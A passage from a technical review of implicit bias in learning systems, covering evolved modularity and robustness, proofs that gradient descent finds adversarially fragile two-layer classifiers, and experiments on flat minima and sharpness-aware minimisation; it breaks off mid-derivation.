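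To find out why the cost led to modules, the researchers searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, so selecting for performance alone would not favor modular ones. But the lowest-cost networks that performed perfectly were highly modular. Among randomly generated networks, which had not evolved for any task, those with lower costs also tended to be more modular.

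Connection cost raised modularity even when the task was to say whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the task. The increase was smaller than on the divisible task, so the task's structure also mattered. In tests with five separate logic problems, selecting for both performance and low connection cost produced a module for each problem in nearly every run, while selecting for performance alone almost never did.

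Several controls support the conclusion that selection against connections was the cause. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, so short wires were not essential. Rewarding a random number instead of penalizing connections did not produce the effect, so a second objective alone was not enough. When mutations were ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them, the number of connections did not change and no modules formed.

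In Sober's terms, there was selection for low connection cost and selection of modularity. The fitness criteria did not include how connections were grouped, so a non-modular network with the same performance and cost would have scored just as well. Modularity was therefore a byproduct, at least at first. Clune and colleagues hesitate to call it a spandrel because modules that arise this way also help a population adapt faster, and selection in a changing environment could favour them for that reason. Without some initial cause such as connection cost, there might be too little modularity for this later selection to act on.

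In their experiments, alternating goals also produced modular networks. Only when the goals switched frequently were these networks about as modular as those evolved with a connection cost and a fixed goal. Combining alternating goals with a connection cost raised modularity further. Changing goals can therefore produce modularity, and the failed replication shows that the effect is sensitive to the details of the algorithm. After reading a preprint of the paper, another group obtained the same main result for connection cost while evolving designs for the communication networks on computer chips.

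### Useful modules that evolution does not reach

Modular networks are not always the most efficient. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) builds on an earlier comparison by Tosh and McNally of networks with fixed wiring. Each network had to respond to 100 randomly chosen input patterns and ignore the other 156. A modular network did worse than one of two non-modular alternatives when the networks had 25 neurons, but better than both when they had 145. This may be because each part of a large non-modular network receives many inputs that are irrelevant to its work.

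Tosh then let the wiring of the larger network evolve. It began fully connected, with 4,608 links between the inputs and the hidden layer, each of which could switch on or off. After 10,000 generations, about half were on, and they formed no clearer modules than a shuffled version of the same wiring. These networks also performed considerably worse than the earlier ones with fixed wiring, so evolution had not found a better alternative to modules. Tosh varied the mutation rates, the task, the size of the network and the starting wiring, but modules never evolved. He concludes that evolution by small steps became stuck at non-modular solutions, though he acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive.

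Tosh also tested whether duplication could produce modularity, by training a small network, copying it whole, giving the copy its own inputs and letting both parts continue to evolve. Repeating this produced 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 modules. Performance fell after each duplication but eventually rose above its earlier level, with longer declines in the larger networks. The experiment shows that duplication can lead to a working modular network, but the improvement can't be credited to modularity alone, because part of it may have come from the new information that each module's inputs added.

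Whether modularity evolves can also depend on how mutations change connection strengths. In most simulations, a mutation adds a random number to the strength of a connection. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares this with multiplying the strength by a random number, which it describes as closer to biology. When particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs, only multiplication led to modular networks. If a connection has a strength of 0.01, doubling or halving it leaves it close to zero, while adding or subtracting 0.1 does not. Under multiplication, populations therefore concentrate around solutions in which many connections have strengths near zero.

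This cause lies in how the search works, not in how success is measured, so it resembles an optimiser's implicit bias. Gradient descent adds each step to the weights, but it can have a similar effect where weights multiply each other. In the two-weight model that computes abx, the product ab changes at the rate −2(ab − 1)(a² + b²). When both weights are small, this product changes slowly, much as a weak connection does under mutations that multiply its strength.

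### Where biological robustness comes from

Organisms tolerate many mutations, which their offspring can inherit, as well as non-heritable disturbances such as bad weather. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, call tolerance of heritable changes genetic robustness. Biologists divide its possible origins into adaptive, congruent and intrinsic, as Masel and Siegal (2009) summarise in *Robustness*.

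Robustness to mutation is adaptive if selection favored it because it reduces the harm that mutations do. It is congruent if it is a byproduct of robustness to the environment. For example, a protein that evolved to keep its shape in the heat may also keep it when a mutation replaces one of its building blocks. Robustness is intrinsic if it comes with the system's main function. For example, if one slow reaction limits the speed of a chemical pathway, a mutation that slightly slows another reaction may do little harm, even though selection never favored this tolerance.

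Such selection needs frequent mutations, because tolerating mutations does little to help an organism when they are rare. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested its effect in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, make random copying errors and compete for space. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from its own ancestor, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart. When the two competed, the faster program won at low mutation rates, but the slower program won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

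A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let a program make w copies in a given time, with an average of U mutations per copy, and let a share d of mutations be fatal. If mutations strike independently, the number of viable copies is

w × e^(−Ud)

Suppose the fast program has w = 1.5 and d = 0.8, and the slow one has w = 1 and d = 0.4. At U = 0.5, the fast program leaves about 1.00 viable copies and the slow one 0.82. At U = 2, the fast program leaves 0.30 and the slow one 0.45. The slow program leaves more viable copies when the mutation rate is above about one per copy.

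Wilke and colleagues called the outcome "survival of the flattest" because the slower programs occupied flatter regions of the fitness landscape, where a small change in the program made little difference to its success. At high mutation rates, this flatness was itself an advantage, so selection favored it. The advantage shrinks rapidly as mutations become rarer. At U = 0.01, the difference in tolerance between the two imaginary programs gives the more tolerant one an advantage of only 0.4%, which a slight difference in copying speed would outweigh. Congruent and intrinsic explanations are therefore more plausible where mutations are rare.

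### Noise, error correction and modules

*Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) reports that Boolean networks evolved under noise developed both robustness and modules. Each node in these networks is either 0 or 1. At each step, a table determines a node's next value from the values of a few other nodes, and random noise then flips each value with a probability of about 1%. Both the tables and the connections can mutate. The researchers set two input nodes, let the network run for several steps and compared an output node with the correct answer. They varied when they read the output, so a network had to maintain its answer despite the noise.

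The two basic tasks were AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of them is. In over 80% of the runs, the evolved network's error rate was lower than the noise rate, which is how often noise flipped a single node. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than the noise rate. The networks achieved this with error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly. For example, if three nodes hold the same bit and each flips 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The evolved networks typically had eight nodes and settled into one pattern for the answer 0 and a nearly opposite pattern for 1. When noise flipped a node in the AND network that the paper describes in detail, the pattern recovered within a step or two.

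The measure of success did not include codes, but they evolved because they lowered the error rate under noise. They also protected the networks against mutations. A mutation was fatal if it left the network unable to compute AND correctly even without noise. Most mutations were fatal to networks without a code, but only a small percentage were fatal to networks with one. A network with a code was as likely to survive three mutations in a row as a network without one was to survive a single mutation. This is congruent robustness, since selection against errors from noise also produced tolerance of mutations.

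McCourt and colleagues argue that this tolerance made evolution more effective. A population that survives more mutations can explore further from a good network and find a better code, which protects it against still more mutations. They use this to explain why so many runs found codes after examining about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks. The mutation tests fit the explanation but don't establish it, because selection under noise would favor a better code even if the code didn't help the search. To test the explanation, an experiment would have to remove the protection against mutations while keeping the protection against noise.

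The modules appeared when the task had separate parts. In one test, networks had to compute AND for two independent pairs of inputs. Networks evolved with noise split into two halves with no links between them, the maximum modularity on the Q measure. Networks evolved without noise, but under otherwise identical conditions, looked like random graphs. In other tests, the two computations shared an input or one depended on the other, and links remained between the modules where information had to pass. McCourt and colleagues illustrate these structures with examples, so the evidence for how regularly modules form is weaker than the evidence for codes, which comes from 150 runs.

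They suggest that noise penalizes both connections and nodes, because errors spread along connections and every additional node can fail. This resembles the connection cost that Clune and colleagues imposed, but it comes from the noise instead of a term in the score. Noise doesn't penalize all connections equally, though. A single node that reads two inputs can compute XOR without noise, but with noise, evolution seemed to need nodes that could read four others to reach a low error rate, at least in the time available. Connections inside a module can help to correct errors, while a link between two unrelated computations can only spread them. Separating unrelated computations therefore lowers the error rate, which makes the case for selection for modularity stronger here than in the retina experiments.

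### What carries over to gradient descent

Some of these findings are about the networks themselves, so they hold whatever method is used to find the networks. Perfect solutions to the retina task exist at many levels of modularity, and networks with little wiring tend to be modular even when untrained. But these findings come from very small networks. The retina networks had at most 129 weights and biases, far fewer than even the small image classifiers described earlier. In Tosh and McNally's comparison, modular networks went from doing worse than non-modular ones to doing better as size increased, so results from small networks may not hold for large ones.

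Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how they remove connections. A mutation can delete a connection, and selection can then act on any difference in fitness between the networks with and without it. Gradient descent changes weights by small amounts and seldom brings one to exactly zero. It also can't directly minimize the number of connections, because shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves that number the same. Engineers therefore have to use a substitute, such as a penalty on the sizes of the weights. Clune and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the result may depend on the learning method. Jacobs and Jordan reported in 1992 that a network which learned under pressure for short connections became more modular, but Bullinaria did not find the same effect when he tried other learning algorithms in 2001.

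Changing goals may also matter less under gradient descent. The proposed advantage of modules is that fewer parameters have to mutate correctly after each switch. Gradient descent doesn't depend on random mutations, because each step adjusts all the weights together. Modules might still prevent a change to one subtask from spoiling another, but the retina experiments don't measure this benefit in networks trained by gradient descent.

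Survival of the flattest depends on inherited errors, because the average success of a program's mutated copies affects whether its lineage wins. Ordinary gradient descent has no such pressure toward robustness unless noise disturbs the weights while the network computes its loss, as in the two-weight model. The random batches of SGD instead disturb the path the weights take during training, so whether they have a similar effect needs separate evidence.

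The Boolean-network results may not depend on having a population. McCourt and colleagues found that combining parts of two parents worked little better than a simple local search, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements. Qian and colleagues, who started from the Boolean study, found that noise also produced modules under gradient descent, but only when the noise grew with a neuron's activity.

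## Proofs that gradient descent can prefer fragile classifiers

Trained image classifiers often lack adversarial robustness. Several theorems since 2022 show that, for some simple tasks, gradient descent approaches a fragile network even though a robust one exists. "Fragile" here means that a change to the input much smaller than the distance between the two classes can reverse the network's classification.

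Earlier theorems showed this weakness in networks with random weights, but training changes the weights, so those results may not apply to trained networks. The newer proofs start from a general result about the kind of network training produces.

### Margins and the direction of the weights

The theorems concern tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. The network maps an input x to a number N(x), whose sign is the predicted label. For an example with label y, yN(x) is positive if the prediction is right. The exponential loss for that example is e^(−yN(x)), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), is almost the same when yN(x) is large. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so even after the network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs still lower the loss and the weights keep growing.

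The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron j, wⱼ · x is the weighted sum of its inputs, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. Doubling all the weights and biases makes the output four times as large but doesn't change its sign. Networks that scale this way are called homogeneous. Their classifications depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning the proportions between them.

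Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, worked out which directions gradient flow can approach. Suppose that the loss becomes low enough to guarantee a correct answer on every training example. The direction then converges to a stationary point of this problem, where θ stands for all the weights and biases together and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

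The network's margin is the smallest value of yᵢN(xᵢ). Finding the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a fixed size, so researchers call this margin maximisation.

A stationary point, or KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), meets certain conditions that the best solution must also meet, but it isn't necessarily the best solution. For these networks the conditions include

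wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

The number sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is exactly at its threshold. The number λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) is exactly 1. Each neuron's incoming weights are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. If researchers can prove that every network satisfying the conditions is fragile, they don't need to trace the path of training. The result holds for any starting weights and any number of neurons, as long as training gets every example right.

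In any direction that classifies the training set correctly, large enough weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. These directions all have the same limiting loss, so gradient descent's preference for some of them is an implicit bias. The bias still comes from the loss, because among large weights with the same sum of squares, those with a larger margin have a lower loss.

For a linear classifier, N(x) = w · x, a large margin also means robustness. If yN(x) is at least 1 for every example, then every example is at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary where the answer changes, and the smallest weights that satisfy this condition give the greatest distance. With a hidden layer, a network can have a large margin even when examples lie close to the boundary.

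### Training points at right angles

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) considered m training points in d dimensions, each at distance √d from the origin. Their theorem requires the points to be nearly at right angles to each other, with m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest value of |xᵢ · xⱼ| for any two of them. Each label must also make up at least some fixed share of the data.

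Two points at right angles are √(2d) apart, so a boundary between them can be far from both. For m training points, Vardi and colleagues constructed a network with one neuron per point that withstands any change shorter than a fixed fraction of √d. But at every stationary point, a change of order √(d/m) reverses the network's answer on every training point. If m is about d and the products xᵢ · xⱼ between different points stay bounded, the length of this change doesn't grow with d. For random points, the theorem allows m to be about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the harmful change is then about d^(1/4) long.

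A single perturbation, a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, works for the whole dataset when an attacker subtracts it from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. Because it depends only on the data, it fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could approach. This agrees with findings that one perturbation can fool a real network on many images, and that perturbations made for one network often fool others.

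An example from the paper shows why margin maximisation can reduce robustness. The dataset has 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, each on its own axis at a distance of 100 from the origin, and half are labelled positive. Each point has a neuron whose incoming weights point towards it and whose outgoing weight is its label. In a robust version of the network, every neuron has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when the input is more than halfway to its point. Moving a data point by less than 50 therefore leaves the other neurons inactive and the answer correct.

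A second version has no biases and half the incoming weights. It gives the same outputs on the training points, but the sum of squares is 10,001 instead of 20,004, so it is better by the standard of margin maximisation. But its neurons are all on the verge of becoming active. If an attacker adds 0.04% of each of the 5,000 negative points to a positive one, 5,000 negative neurons respond slightly, and their effects add up. The total change has a length of only 2.83 but turns the output from 1 to −1.

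The general proof first shows that yN(x) = 1 for every training point. It then considers what happens when the attacker subtracts the harmful vector from a positive point. The inputs to neurons with positive outgoing weights cannot rise, because those neurons' weights contain the positive examples with a plus sign and the negative ones with a minus sign. The signs are reversed for neurons with negative outgoing weights, so their inputs rise. The first part of the change brings any inactive neurons in this second group up to their thresholds. The rest increases the amount the group subtracts from N(x) by at least 2, which takes N(x) from 1 to −1 or below.

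Although the theorem covers only small datasets, the weakness also appeared in larger ones. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d as large as 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the answer on every point at or near the margin, a group that included at least 92% of the training points. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the results are not evidence about networks that generalise.

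### Generalisation and fragility from the same bias

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to new examples by replacing the single points with clusters. Each of the k clusters has one label and a centre at distance √d from the origin, and the centres must be nearly at right angles to one another. Each example is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each dimension. The training set can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but needs at least k ln²(d) examples, which is enough to include every cluster with high probability.

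Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every stationary point classifies almost all new examples correctly. They also constructed a network with one neuron per cluster that does this and withstands changes of up to √d/8. But if each label has a substantial share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) is enough to make every stationary point misclassify almost all new examples. With √d clusters, this is again about d^(1/4). The gap in robustness between the trained networks and the constructed one therefore widens as the number of clusters grows.

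Good generalisation and fragility both follow from how the stationary points combine the clusters. Together, the neurons with positive outgoing weights have large components towards every positive centre, and the other neurons have large components towards every negative centre. A new example from a positive cluster is closely aligned with its own centre and nearly at right angles to the others, so the positive neurons outweigh the negative ones and the network classifies it correctly. But the output also responds to movement along all the other centres, so an attacker can move the example a little along each and the effects add up. The robust network avoids this because, near any example, only the neuron for that example's cluster is active.

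A classifier can fit training data from these clusters without being fragile. When the noise is small enough, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also answers correctly on new examples, and reversing its answers takes a change to the input of order √d.

The loss here has no term for generalisation or fragility. Both are byproducts of the implicit bias towards a large margin, which lowers the loss only on the training examples. So evidence that implicit bias makes networks generalise is no reason to expect it to make them adversarially robust.

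### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights that training produces in a similar setting. The result assumes cluster centres at exact right angles to each other, small starting weights and fixed outgoing weights. After a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, every neuron with a positive outgoing weight points along the average of the positive centres, and every other neuron points along the average of the negative ones. The paper calls this feature averaging because the centres are the features in this task.

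Suppose there are 16 clusters in 100 dimensions, eight for each label, with every centre at a distance of 10 from the origin. The averaging network needs only two neurons. One adds up the input's components along the eight positive centres, and the other does the same for the negative centres. The weights are scaled so that each neuron's response is 1 at its own centres. The output is the first response minus the second, so it is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one.

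Starting at a positive centre, an attacker subtracts 1/16 of each positive centre and adds 1/16 of each negative one. The first neuron's response falls from 1 to 1/2, the second's rises from 0 to 1/2, and the output is 0. Any further movement in the same direction makes the answer wrong. Each of the 16 steps is 0.625 long. Because the steps are at right angles, their combined length is only √16 × 0.625 = 2.5, while their effects on the output add up. In general, the output reaches 0 at a distance of √(d/k) from the centre.

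A network with one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold halfway to its cluster's centre, withstands any change shorter than 5 to an input at a cluster centre, however many clusters there are. But it needs larger weights. When each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to minimise the sum of squares, that sum is about 33 for this network and about 1.1 for the averaging network. Both networks have a margin of 1 at the centres, so margin maximisation strongly favours averaging. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the cause is the path of training, and they don't need to assume that the network ever reaches a stationary point.

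### Labels for each cluster

With only two labels, a network can reach a low loss without distinguishing between clusters that share a label. Li and colleagues therefore studied training with a separate label for each cluster. Their network converts its k outputs into probabilities, and they form a two-way classifier by adding up the probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single centre and that the two-way classifier withstands changes of order √d, the best possible apart from a constant factor.

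The cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues built a network in which the neuron for each cluster points along the sum of all the centres with the same two-way label, with its own centre counted twice. At its own centre, this neuron responds twice as strongly as the neuron for any other cluster with that label. The network therefore identifies the clusters correctly with very low loss, but a change of order √(d/k) still reverses its two-way answer. Both this network and the one gradient descent finds tell the clusters apart, which is what the cluster labels select for. The robustness comes from gradient descent's implicit bias, the same bias that produces fragility when training uses only the two-way labels.

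Li and colleagues tested the theory on artificial clusters and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the two-label version, they merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another. They replaced the final layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only the new part. With two labels, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards the average features of all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels they pointed mainly towards those of one class. The theory predicts this, but the earlier training may already have separated the ten classes, so the result doesn't show that feature averaging happens throughout a deep network.

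They also trained deep networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the two-label task was to tell odd from even. To compare the networks fairly, they converted the ten-label networks' outputs into two-way answers. The networks trained with ten labels were right more often under attacks of increasing size, both on these two collections and on the artificial clusters. Finer labels therefore improved robustness in real networks, but they also gave the networks more information about the images, which could help in ways other than preventing averaging.

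### A different activation function

Changing the neurons can also alter which solution training prefers. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. For an input of length 1, the response of a neuron becomes

ReLU(w · x) × (cosine of the angle between w and x)^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, a neuron responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights. In the example with 16 clusters, the cosine of the angle between each of the eight positive centres and their average is 1/√8. Raising p from 1 to 3 therefore reduces the response of a neuron that points along the average by seven eighths at each centre, but doesn't change how strongly a neuron that points directly at a centre responds to that centre.

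Min and Vidal compared two hand-built classifiers, one that uses average directions and one that uses separate centres with polynomial neurons. The cluster centres are at distance 1 from the origin, so lengths are smaller by a factor of √d than in the earlier theorems. With k clusters and little noise, an input change slightly longer than 1/√k is enough to make the averaging classifier fail. The classifier with separate centres withstands changes of almost √2/2, half the distance between two centres.

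Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights leads to the averaging classifier when p = 1 and to the robust one when p is between 3 and some upper limit. The weights first change direction while staying small, and grow only later. In the first phase, an ordinary ReLU neuron turns towards the equally weighted sum of all the examples that activate it, each signed by its label, so it tends towards an average. A polynomial neuron gives more weight to the examples closest to its current direction, so it tends towards a single centre. They proved part of the conjecture for a training set that contained only the centres, and simulations with ten clusters agreed with all of it.

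Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU neurons in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that, with polynomial neurons, gradient flow finds a classifier that is as robust as possible for clusters of this kind. It does so without adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the data.

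Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. Polynomial neurons again made the networks more robust, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the explanation based on clusters doesn't fully account for this improvement. Min and Vidal suggest instead that the networks kept a greater variety of patterns in their hidden layer.

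With the same data, two labels and type of loss, the activation function can determine whether training finds a robust solution. The fragility in the earlier theorems therefore comes from the optimiser and architecture together.

### Network size and smoothness

A different explanation of fragility is that networks are too small. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke supported it in 2021 with a law that relates size to smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The averaging network in the 16-cluster example has a constant of 0.4, so an output of 1 cannot fall to zero unless the input moves by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. A small constant guarantees robustness as long as the outputs on the examples are not close to zero.

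According to Frei and colleagues' summary of the law, a network with few parameters cannot, under certain assumptions, both fit its training data exactly and have a small Lipschitz constant. Fitting the data smoothly then requires many more parameters than just fitting it. The law gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so it does not show that training will make large networks smooth.

The theorems on margin maximisation hold for any number of neurons, including far more than a robust solution needs. A large network may therefore have room for a robust solution that training doesn't reach. In feature averaging, for instance, additional neurons point along the same two average directions and don't move the decision boundary.

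### How far the assumptions are from practice

The clusters in these theorems are much simpler than real images. Frei and colleagues' assumptions imply that a linear classifier could separate the two labels almost perfectly, although they conjecture that their results also hold for many more clusters, where it could not. Their condition on the data is also demanding at realistic sizes. Even with centres at exact right angles, it requires

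k(4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

With σ = 1, the condition allows two clusters only if the data have more than a million dimensions, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. With much less noise, σ = 1/√d, it allows up to 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues require d to be at least of order k¹⁰, or ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is about 1. These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but the effect may occur without them. In their experiment with ten artificial clusters, Li and colleagues observed feature averaging in only 3,072 dimensions.

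The results on stationary points also describe a limit that training may approach very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons and one input, trained on two examples, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. In this case a large margin and robustness agree, because the boundary moves towards 0, as far as possible from both examples. But after t steps, its distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, multiplied by a constant that depends on the starting weights. The rate is this slow because the slope of the exponential loss shrinks as the outputs increase, which slows the growth of the weights.

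For almost all starting weights, halving the remaining distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. A distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps to halve and about a trillion to halve again. Smorodinsky and colleagues treat this as a warning about proofs that gradient flow leads to robust networks, since real training may stop long before it reaches the limit. The warning also applies to proofs of fragility that rely on the limit. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The analysis by Li and colleagues covers a finite number of steps, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

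The result on margin maximisation also holds for networks with more than two layers, but in its original form it requires a homogeneous network. This excludes many modern architectures, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to a broad class of non-homogeneous networks under the exponential loss. However, a deep network that maximises its margin is not necessarily fragile. The fragility proofs depend on the simple form of the stationary points in two-layer networks, where each neuron's incoming weights are a sum of training inputs. In deeper layers, the weights would combine features the network has learned, which might be more or less robust than the original inputs.

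The choice of optimiser could also change the outcome. Smorodinsky and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam have different implicit biases, so results about gradient flow may not apply to them. For linear models, some methods reach the largest margin much faster than gradient descent, but it isn't clear that these have the same bias in networks with hidden layers. In the MNIST experiment with odd and even digits, Min and Vidal went outside the conditions of the theory by training with Adam from starting weights of ordinary size, and the polynomial neurons still made the networks more robust.

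## Experiments on flat minima and on replacing the optimiser

Most of the proofs above concern gradient flow on the whole dataset, but practitioners train on small random batches, which make every step noisy. On one popular account, networks generalise because this noise steers their weights to flat minima, where they do better on new data. Researchers have tested this account by measuring flatness and by training networks without the noise or even without gradients.

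### How noise could lead to flat minima

The link between flatness and generalisation dates from the 1990s. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) recounts that researchers later used it to explain why SGD often generalises better with small batches than with large ones.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) compares SGD with a physical process in which the weights drift downhill while random kicks disturb them. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights at a point with loss L is proportional to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T measures the strength of the kicks. In SGD, a higher learning rate makes the noise stronger and a larger batch makes it weaker.

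Suppose two minima have the same loss, and the loss rises by hu²/2 at a distance u from each, where the curvature h is 1 at the flat minimum and 100 at the sharp one. The total probability around a minimum is proportional to 1/√h, so the weights spend ten times as long near the flat one. With many weights, these ratios multiply across directions, so a minimum with half the curvature of another in each of 100 directions is about 10¹⁵ times as likely.

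The noise makes training more likely to end in the flat minimum because that minimum takes up more space. But the comparison with physics is exact only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, which isn't true of SGD. The learning rate η has a separate effect, because gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η.

Flatness might help on new data because the loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss. If this moves the minimum a little, a network at a flat minimum still has a low loss, while one at a sharp minimum may not.

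To test this, researchers need a measure of sharpness. A common one is the largest rise in the loss within a distance r of the solution:

sharpness = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε no longer than r

For small r, this is about r²/2 times the curvature in the steepest direction.

### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function. In the two-weight model abx, moving (a, b) from (1, 1) to (100, 1/100) raises the sharpness for r = 0.1 from about 0.02 to 100, but the outputs stay the same, so the two networks generalise equally well.

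Flatness in this sense is therefore not necessary for generalisation. But training can't settle at every solution, and the flatter solutions among those it reaches might still generalise better.

One remedy for the rescaling problem is adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. If both weights in the example grow by 5%, their product becomes 1.1025 and the loss becomes about 0.01 for either solution.

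Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested measures of this kind in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They trained image classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the language model BERT. In several cases, the sharper solutions did better under distribution shift. Scherlis and Belrose, however, call the link between flatness and generalisation fairly robust despite the counterexamples in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). These views are compatible if the link is a tendency that holds for some data and some kinds of test.

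In recent theory, the link between flatness and generalisation also depends on the data. Suppose that the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional pieces of a much larger space. Theorists have proved that solutions flat enough for gradient descent to settle at have a generalisation error that falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of examples. The dimension of the larger space doesn't affect this rate, but the guarantee is weak. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples when m is 1, and about 17 million times as many when m is 10.

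### Rewarding flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, makes flatness an explicit target. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient g and moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, where the loss is close to the worst in the neighbourhood. It computes the gradient again there, returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient:

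new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w + ρg/‖g‖)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximately minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. It therefore favours the flatter of two minima even when the ordinary loss is zero at both. Each step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice the computation of an ordinary gradient step.

SAM often improves accuracy on new images, but this doesn't show that flatness is the cause, because the algorithm also changes the path the weights take. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that flatness guaranteed generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness sometimes failed as a result. Sometimes, though, these algorithms still found solutions that generalised when equally flat ones that didn't were available, so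 something besides flatness must explain their success in those cases.

### Training without random batches

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks need the noise of SGD to generalise well. They removed the noise by computing every gradient on the whole training set, and added explicit regularisation, meaning extra terms in the loss that discourage some solutions. On a standard image benchmark, this training matched the accuracy of SGD but took far longer.

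One such case is enough to refute the claim that generalisation requires noisy gradients. The noise may still have an effect in ordinary training, since the extra terms in the loss may reproduce that effect. If so, training now selects through the loss for what SGD favoured implicitly. The experiment also doesn't test whether gradients matter, because full-batch training still follows them.

At least one property does depend on batch size. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) trained networks on targets that depend on only some of the inputs, such as the sine of the sum of the first few. Small-batch and full-batch training reached similar losses, but the first-layer weights from the irrelevant inputs shrank towards zero only with small batches. With full batches, later layers removed the influence of those inputs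 instead.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. The output is again abx, but x and the target y are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, so x carries no information about y. The best output is always zero, which requires only one of the weights to be zero. For a single example, the slope of the squared error is gb for the weight a and ga for the weight b, where g = 2(ab − xy). After one step of gradient descent,

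new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

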